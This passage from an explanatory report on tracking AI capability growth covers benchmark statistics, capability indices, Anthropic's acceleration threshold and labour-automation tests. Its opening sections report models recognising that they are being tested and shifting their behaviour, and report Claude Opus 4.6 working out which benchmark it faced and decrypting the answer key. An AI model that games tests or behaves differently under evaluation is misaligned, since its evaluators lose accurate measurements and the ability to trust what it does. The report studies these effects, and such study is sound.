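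Newer models also recognise tests better when asked directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. A question that works well with one model can give near-chance results with another, so a low score may reflect the wording of the question rather than the model's ability to recognise tests.

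*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that knowledge are only weakly linked in open models, though it examined changes in behaviour closely in just one model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes the evidence that awareness changes behaviour as mixed, and cites work in which models reacted more to safety tests than to capability tests. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of one model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

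*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that models voiced awareness of being tested in about 3% to 6% of runs on safety tests, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. As a rough estimate, even the top of both ranges would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (0.06 × 18). The true effect could be larger if models often recognise a test without writing it down, or smaller if the most blatant requests cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

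Cheating is the clearest documented harm to capability scores. Heidari and colleagues describe two BrowseComp problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried an ordinary search, failed, then worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. After a more thorough search for leaked answers of all kinds, Anthropic lowered both of the model's BrowseComp scores by only 0.24 points.

Testers can make a test harder to recognize by removing obvious clues and mixing in tasks from real use. For example, a tester could give the model the furniture maker's actual September ledger, with permission, alongside ledgers from invented companies. If the model does much better or worse on the invented ones and the work is equally hard, one possible reason is that it recognized the test. Reading the runs where the model mentions a test may show whether it then changed its approach.

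### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose a model solves 25 of 50 tasks. The standard error estimates how far its score would typically fall from the score on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With p as the share solved and n as the number of tasks,

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from 36% to 64%.

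If a second model takes a different set of 50 tasks, both scores carry this error. The standard error of the gap is √(7.1² + 7.1²) ≈ 10 points, so the gap has to be about 20 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If both models take the same tasks, an easy or hard set raises or lowers both scores together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the gap is then usually close to that of a single score. With 50 tasks, a gap of about 14 points is therefore usually enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

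The exact threshold depends on which tasks each model solved. Say model A solves 25 of 50 tasks and model B solves 31, a gap of 12 points. If B solved everything that A did and six more, the standard error of the gap is 4.6 points, and the lead probably isn't luck. If A solved nine tasks that B missed and B solved 15 that A missed, the standard error is 9.6 points, and the same lead could easily be luck. The two overall scores aren't enough for this calculation, which is a good reason to publish results for each task.

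These formulas are approximations, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that they can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They are least accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves 50 of 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 95% would solve all 50 about one time in 13.

Running the same 50 tasks again can't replace adding more. The error has two sources: the model's answers vary from one run to the next, and another 50 tasks might have been easier or harder. With k runs of each task,

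SE = √((V_tasks + V_answers / k) / n)

where V_tasks measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and V_answers how much its results vary on a single task. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on half the tasks and a 20% chance on the rest. Then V_tasks = 0.09 and V_answers = 0.16.

| Test | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
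| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | no limit | 4.2 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points |

A tester who treated the ten runs as 500 separate tasks would report a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.6. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for these calculations, notes that in practice the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one.

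Tasks that share material cause a similar problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for models tending to get related questions right or wrong together. APEX-Accounting has 160 tasks but only ten companies, or about 16 tasks each. If results within a company had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the variance of the average score would rise by a factor of 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, and the 160 tasks would give only as much information as 40 independent ones.

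Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that telling two models apart takes a gap of about 8 points with one run of each, but only 2 to 4 points with many. Repeated runs can therefore show which model is better at problems like those in HumanEval, but they don't make those problems more like the work a tracker wants to forecast.

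### Is the human baseline comparable?

A claim that a model has reached human level can be wrong even when the model's score is sound, because the people it was compared with may have had less time, worse tools or little reason to try. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 proposal, says that people should be tested under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. It recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

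That sample suits a question about human abilities in general, but not the furniture maker's question. Most adults have never closed a set of accounts, so a model could beat their average and still be no use to the furniture maker. To judge whether a model can take over a job, the tester needs to compare it with people who do that job.

Even professionals may give an unstable baseline. The twelve accountants in Mercor's study averaged 37%, but their scores varied so widely that another twelve could easily have averaged ten points more or less. Claude Opus 5's perfect score is well above that range, but a model that scored 45% would not clearly have beaten the accountants.

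Pay can also affect the result. People who earn a fixed fee per task benefit from giving up early on hard tasks, while people paid by the hour have no reason to hurry. METR avoids part of this problem by paying people to work as fast as they can. When the score matters more than speed, a reasonable choice would be to pay a bonus for correct work and give people enough time to finish.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks testers to report how many people took the human version of the test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any differences from the AI test. Testers in other fields could use the same list and add pay and time limits.

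### A checklist for reading a published score

1. Who checked the tasks, and did they read successes as well as failures? How did they choose which ones to read?
2. When did the tasks become public, and could the model look up answers during the test?
3. Which harness, tools and budget did the model have? How many attempts counted, and how many tasks did it refuse?
4. Did anyone read the runs for cheating or signs that the model recognised the test, and how did that change the score?
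5. How many separate tasks are there, after allowing for repeated runs and shared material? Is the gap between the models at least twice its standard error?
6. Who were the people in the human baseline, and did they have similar tools, enough time and a reason to do well?

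## Combining measures, reading the trend and setting thresholds

After checking each score, a tracker still has dozens of numbers on different scales. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so most scores cover only a short period. Developers also run different tests, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common.

A capability index gets round this by estimating one score per model from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table.

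### How the index links models

Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predict the score from the difference:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability C equals difficulty D, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty.

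Solving for the difference gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

In an invented example, an old model took only an easy bookkeeping quiz and a new model took only a hard month-end test. Both scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the quiz and 27% on the month-end test. Both slopes are set to 1 and the quiz's difficulty to 0.

1. The old model's capability is ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.
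2. The third model's capability is ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.
3. On the month-end test, the third model's result gives 2 − D = ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1, so D = 3.
4. The new model's capability is therefore 3 + 1 = 4.

The two models had the same raw score, but the new one is three units ahead. The formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on the quiz and the old one would score 12% on the month-end test.

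This result depends on the slopes. If the month-end test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and the new model's capability would be 3, so the lead would be two units instead of three. One shared model isn't enough to determine which slope is right. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores.

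The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the published index, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A 20-point gap is the distance between those two models, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Across the models that METR had also tested, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median was 62%.

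It also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

Small leads mean little when the ranges around the scores overlap. In an edition with data to December 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (range 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (range 149.0 to 157.0).

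### Do the three capabilities move together?

One number per model is a reasonable summary only if abilities rise and fall together. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many test scores. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest component accounts for this share of the variance:

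share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.78, the share is about 80%. With no correlation it would be 1/12, or 8%.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with the reasoning factor and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The same paper describes a later analysis of a public leaderboard, in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

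Work from 2026 has mostly found a stronger common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4%, but also concludes that structural and predictive tests give conflicting results on whether economic benchmarks are valid. A benchmark can therefore fit the common pattern without predicting what a tracker is meant to predict.

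The studies used different models, tests and methods, so these percentages do not form a trend. They also provide little evidence about long-term planning. The 90% comes from tests of general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, short programs and science questions, none of which requires a model to act over a long period.

Even a very strong common factor would not prove that learning transfers from one ability to another. Suppose a developer trains its models on three separate collections of tasks, for planning, reasoning and bookkeeping, and doubles all three each year. Scores on all three will rise together across its models, even if practice at one does nothing for the others. A common factor can also hide a trade-off. Here are four invented models:

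| Model | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, A | 20 | 30 |
| 2024, B | 30 | 20 |
| 2026, A | 70 | 80 |
| 2026, B | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models, the correlation between reasoning and planning is 0.92, but within each year, the model that scores higher on reasoning scores lower on planning. An analyst who pooled the years would find a strong general factor, most of which would reflect change over time.

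Real data show signs of such differences. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

The best evidence on transfer comes from experiments that change how models are trained, as Huan and colleagues did with mathematics. Researchers can also learn more from published scores by comparing models released within a few months of one another, or by correlating each model's improvement over its predecessor instead of its total score.

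### Profiles instead of one number

Some measures rate each ability separately. The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, and knowledge, learning and memory. Each scale has five levels, and the OECD placed the systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on all of them. Unlike an ECI score, each level comes with a description that a policymaker can read. But AI systems could improve for a long time without reaching the next level, so the scales are too coarse to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

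*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories.

That zero could matter far more than its 10% weight suggests. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90%, yet it would not remember in October how it had treated the furniture maker's van lease in September. If a job's result equals its scarcest input, as in Dafoe's function, the model's result on that job would be zero, which the total alone does not show.

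The scores in a profile are noisier than a combined score because each draws on fewer benchmarks, and tracking more scores raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent series has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

It makes sense to use an index for the long-term trend, alongside separate series for transfer, reasoning and planning. Epoch AI already publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, but neither measures long-term planning.

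### Where the line bends

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading models and found growth of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the published scale. They also tried a line with one bend, which fitted best with the bend in April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95.

Using later data, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and it advised caution about scores from before 2023. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

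A line that is allowed to bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit doesn't prove that growth changed. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) showed acceleration, and two separate straight lines predicted them best. These three measures mostly consist of tasks that a program can score, and they are good evidence of faster progress on that kind of task. They are not independent confirmations, because they cover many of the same models.

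Revisions can also change the result. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds data, and in November 2026 it announced a new statistical method, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the earlier edition and 122 in the data shown that month by Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, at 130.

| GPT-4's score | Gain to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Growth per year |
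|---|---|---|
| 125.8 | 4.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 122 | 8 points | 6.3 points |

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the index rose by 20 points in just under 14 months, or nearly 18 points a year. By this crude comparison, growth became more than five times as fast under the older edition and less than three times as fast under the newer one. Epoch's fitted lines use many more models and are much less sensitive to a single score, but revising old scores still changes, in the same direction, how much recent growth appears to have sped up.

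The latest point on Globaia's chart is Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5's score 15 months earlier. That is a rise of about 19 points a year, faster than the earlier trend, but one new model is too little evidence to conclude that the trend has bent again, especially as the method changed in the same month.

### What forecasters expected

Ho and colleagues checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. A straight line through the scores up to then would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

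Human forecasters have made larger errors in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how quickly scores would rise on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks popular at the time.

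The pattern continued among people who follow AI much more closely. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Globaia reports that three months earlier, even the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for predicting very rapid progress, had put the chance of such a fast pace at less than 4%.

These cases are an incomplete record, and surprises get more attention than forecasts that came true. They still give a tracker good reason not to wait for forecasters to agree before deciding how to respond to fast progress. It is better to choose, before anyone knows the result, which measurement will trigger a response.

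### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has written such a trigger into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The company reaches the threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
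2. AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

The rule usefully specifies a rate, a baseline, a cause and the actions to take. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline stops anyone from producing a doubling by comparing the present with a slow period. Because the rule covers what the company expects as well as what it observes, the company can act before it has a full year of data.

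METR's staff then spent 11 weeks inside the company measuring the rate. The main public figure uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the best estimate is just below the threshold, but the interval includes values well above and below it.

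The ratio also moves with the choice of models:

| Models included | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Those in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| Newer unreleased Anthropic models as well | 1.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The first figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Across all the choices METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the low figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

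The second condition is harder to apply. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If the total is exactly twofold and AI caused 80% of the added speed, then AI alone multiplies progress by 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If the effects multiply instead, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have met the rule if it requires a total of two, mostly because of AI, but not if it requires a factor of two from AI alone.

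The measure also doesn't match the rule. The policy refers to overall progress, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR's trials found models much weaker on work that needs judgment. The policy also doesn't specify how long "sustained" is. Globaia mentions a group of writers who point out that a single jump would fit the data as well as a self-reinforcing process.

People who had read the same policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had not. METR's evaluators, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concluded from the public version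 that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about whether Anthropic has met a rule that it wrote itself.

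### False alarms and late ones

If an alarm goes off without cause, a company spends money on security and monitoring that it could have put off. If it goes off late, the company may already be running models that it can't adequately protect or supervise.

Let p be the probability that a threshold has really been crossed, F the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a late one. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives

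p > F / (F + L)

If being late is four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once p exceeds 20%. If a false alarm is twice as bad as being late, it should wait until p exceeds 67%. Treating METR's interval from 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough spread of probabilities, the chance that progress is at least twice as fast as before is around 40%. That is enough to act on if being late is four times as bad, even though the best estimate is below two. A rule that compares only the best estimate with the threshold ignores how bad each error would be.

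Ho and colleagues tested how often an automatic alarm would be wrong. They simulated histories of AI progress, some with a sudden acceleration and some without, generated benchmark scores from them, and tried to detect the accelerations from the scores alone. With moderate noise, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of the histories that had none, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. When the same method was applied to real data, the ratio in 2024 was 1.95, just below the twofold threshold.

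Suppose there is a 20% chance of a real doubling in a given year, and the method would catch it nine times in ten. Over 1,000 such years, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 304 false ones, so only 37% of its alarms would be real. That is still nearly twice the original 20%, so an alarm is worth investigating, but it is a poor reason on its own to take a drastic step.

Waiting for certainty has a different drawback, because models keep improving in the meantime. METR published its doubts about the July models in November, four months later. At twice the old pace, models progress about as much in four months as they used to in eight.

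Two thresholds can reduce the conflict. Someone tracking long-term planning might write this down before the next models come out:

- **Measure.** The average score on three named planning benchmarks, with the harness and budget fixed, for the best model available each month.
- **First line.** If the average has risen at least 1.5 times as fast over the past year as over the two years before, check the tasks and runs within 30 days, and test the same models on a private benchmark.
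- **Second line.** If the ratio still has at least a 30% chance of being two or more after those checks, take the agreed action.
- **Who decides.** A named person outside the team that built the models, with access to the results for each task.

The rule should also specify the evidence required. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey, including its sample size and question framing.

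The tracker should also keep a frozen copy of the data and calculate the ratio on both the frozen and revised versions. A change to GPT-4's score of the size described above could trigger or cancel an alarm even if no new model had appeared.

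## Testing whether the indicators lead real-world impact

A threshold on a capability score gives useful warning only if the score moves before the effects people care about. An analyst can check this by comparing forecasts of those effects made with and without the scores.

1. Name one outcome and a way to measure it. "Economic impact" is too vague. "The share of small US firms that use AI to close their monthly accounts" is specific enough.
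2. Date both series. A score counts from the day on which forecasters could first read it. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but added it to its chart in May, so that point on the chart couldn't have helped anyone making a forecast in April.
3. Fix the expected delay between the score and the outcome in advance.

In an invented example, earlier data suggest that each one-point rise in a benchmark score is followed two quarters later by a half-point rise in adoption. The rival forecast is that adoption will rise by as much as it did in the previous quarter. Adoption was 8% and then 10% in the two quarters before the test began.

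| Quarter | Benchmark gain two quarters earlier | Forecast without the score | Forecast with the score | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 9 points | 14% | 16.5% | 17% |
| 3 | 10 points | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 5 points | 27% | 24.5% | 24% |

The average error is 1.5 points without the score and 0.25 with it. All of the improvement comes from quarters 2 and 4, when the pace of adoption changed. A real test would take the same form but would need far more than four quarters.

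### Why two rising curves prove little

Measures of AI capability and AI use both rose steeply between 2023 and 2025. The figures for firms below come from the US Census Bureau's business survey.

| Measure | Start | End | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 91 times | about 5 months |
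| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $2 billion (2023) | over $20 billion (2025) | 10 times | about 7 months |
| US firms using AI | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) | 2.7 times | about 18 months |

Growth figures for capability, revenue and adoption depend on the units used, so comparing them does not establish that capability leads, revenue follows and adoption comes last. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 61-fold, while the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 150. The index has no natural zero, so its rise cannot be meaningfully expressed as a multiple. The share of firms using AI started at 3.7% and cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow at most about 27-fold.

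The table can't reveal a delay either. Let x be the logarithm of the indicator, rising by a each month from x₀, and let y be the logarithm of the outcome, rising by b each month from y₀. For any delay of L months,

y(t) = (b/a) × x(t − L) + [y₀ − (b/a) × x₀ + b × L]

L appears only in the constant in square brackets, which the analyst estimates from the data. So delays of three months, 30 months and even minus 12 months, where the outcome leads the indicator, all fit perfectly.

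The useful information is therefore in departures from a steady trend. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in about April 2024. If an outcome had also begun rising faster some months later, and had followed other changes in the index's pace in the same way, an analyst could estimate the delay. Revenue shows no obvious change of this sort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. OpenAI's tenfold rise in two years is close to that rate, at about 3.2 times a year.

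### GDPval

Some newer tests are based on paid work, which places them between ordinary benchmarks and measures of economic impact. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at OpenAI. The paper calls data on adoption and economic growth "lagging indicators", because earlier technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and it aims to assess AI's economic relevance before AI is widely used.

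GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts then compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which.

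In GDPval's first results, on a public set of 220 tasks, the experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. They considered GDPval the closest to saturation of the three tests they reviewed.

A score of 74% doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of these jobs, because each task comes with all the information it requires and the model hands in its work once, with no questions or feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on proprietary software or on talking to other people. That excludes much of the furniture maker's September close, which involves an unfamiliar accounting package and a week's wait for a meter reading. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks are about a future period that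 has since passed, so newer models may be able to look up what happened.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on freelance projects that clients had already paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, took people more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

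| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The rates come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the latest results to July 2026 and reports a top score of 16.1%.

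Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. The first models had one hour per project, while the latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed review. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software, so those two changes alone can't explain the later scores.

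The test also shows that scoring such work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from the 3D model it was supposed to show, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice.

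Models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, which is the most important result for anyone who hopes to forecast freelance work from METR's time horizon. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a professional would write down quickly. A horizon estimated on software tasks therefore can't be converted into an automation rate.

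### When a better score starts to matter

A rising score may have no effect on the economy until it passes a certain point. Suppose a client's employee tries the model first, spends r hours checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result is bad. If the job takes h hours by hand and the model succeeds with probability w, the expected time is

r + (1 − w) × h

This is less than h only if w exceeds r / h. Scale AI, which helped build the Remote Labor Index, says the median project takes about 11.5 hours. If checking takes one hour, the break-even rate is 1 / 11.5, or 8.7%.

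| Automation rate | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2 hours |
| 8.3% | 11.5 hours |
| 15.8% | 10.7 hours |

On these assumptions, the score could more than triple, from 2.5% to 8.3%, without giving anyone a reason to change how they work. A tracker could see the threshold approaching from the score but not from sales. On GDPval, where tasks take seven hours, the break-even rate is only about 14%, and the best model scored far above that in the first results.

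The calculation leaves out the price of the model, which matters when the budget is $150 and the median project is worth $200. It also treats all projects alike, but people learn which jobs a model does well and use it for those, so some use begins well before the average score reaches the break-even rate.

Whether such thresholds give warning depends on how evenly models improve. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on over 6,000 text-based work tasks, collecting more than 60,000 ratings. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If that holds outside text-based work, different jobs should pass their break-even points at different times, and a tracker would see some pass before the rest.

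### Two trials with experienced developers

Software development offers the best field evidence, because developers took up AI early and their tools record what they do. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a range from 2% to 39%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, already had a 50% time horizon of an hour, so at that point the capability had not made these developers faster.

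METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new ones, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives speedups between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

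METR considers the new data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six and 60% on the other four. The true average saving is 27%, but the trial would measure 5% if the developer held back those four.

This problem will get worse as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, capability came before the benefit in this group, but the trials can't show when the change happened or how large it was.

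### One company's target

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its technology chief asked them to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review.)

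Ten months later, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen 109%, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. But other things at the company changed over the same months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

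In the main estimate, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The company had bought the tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment, so most firms would probably take longer to see the same gain.

He and colleagues tested whether the release of three new models had raised output. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The fake release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. Output and AI use were both rising so steadily that almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

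### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, had a much larger sample, of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also followed the work from individual lines of code to finished releases. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

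| Measure of output | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

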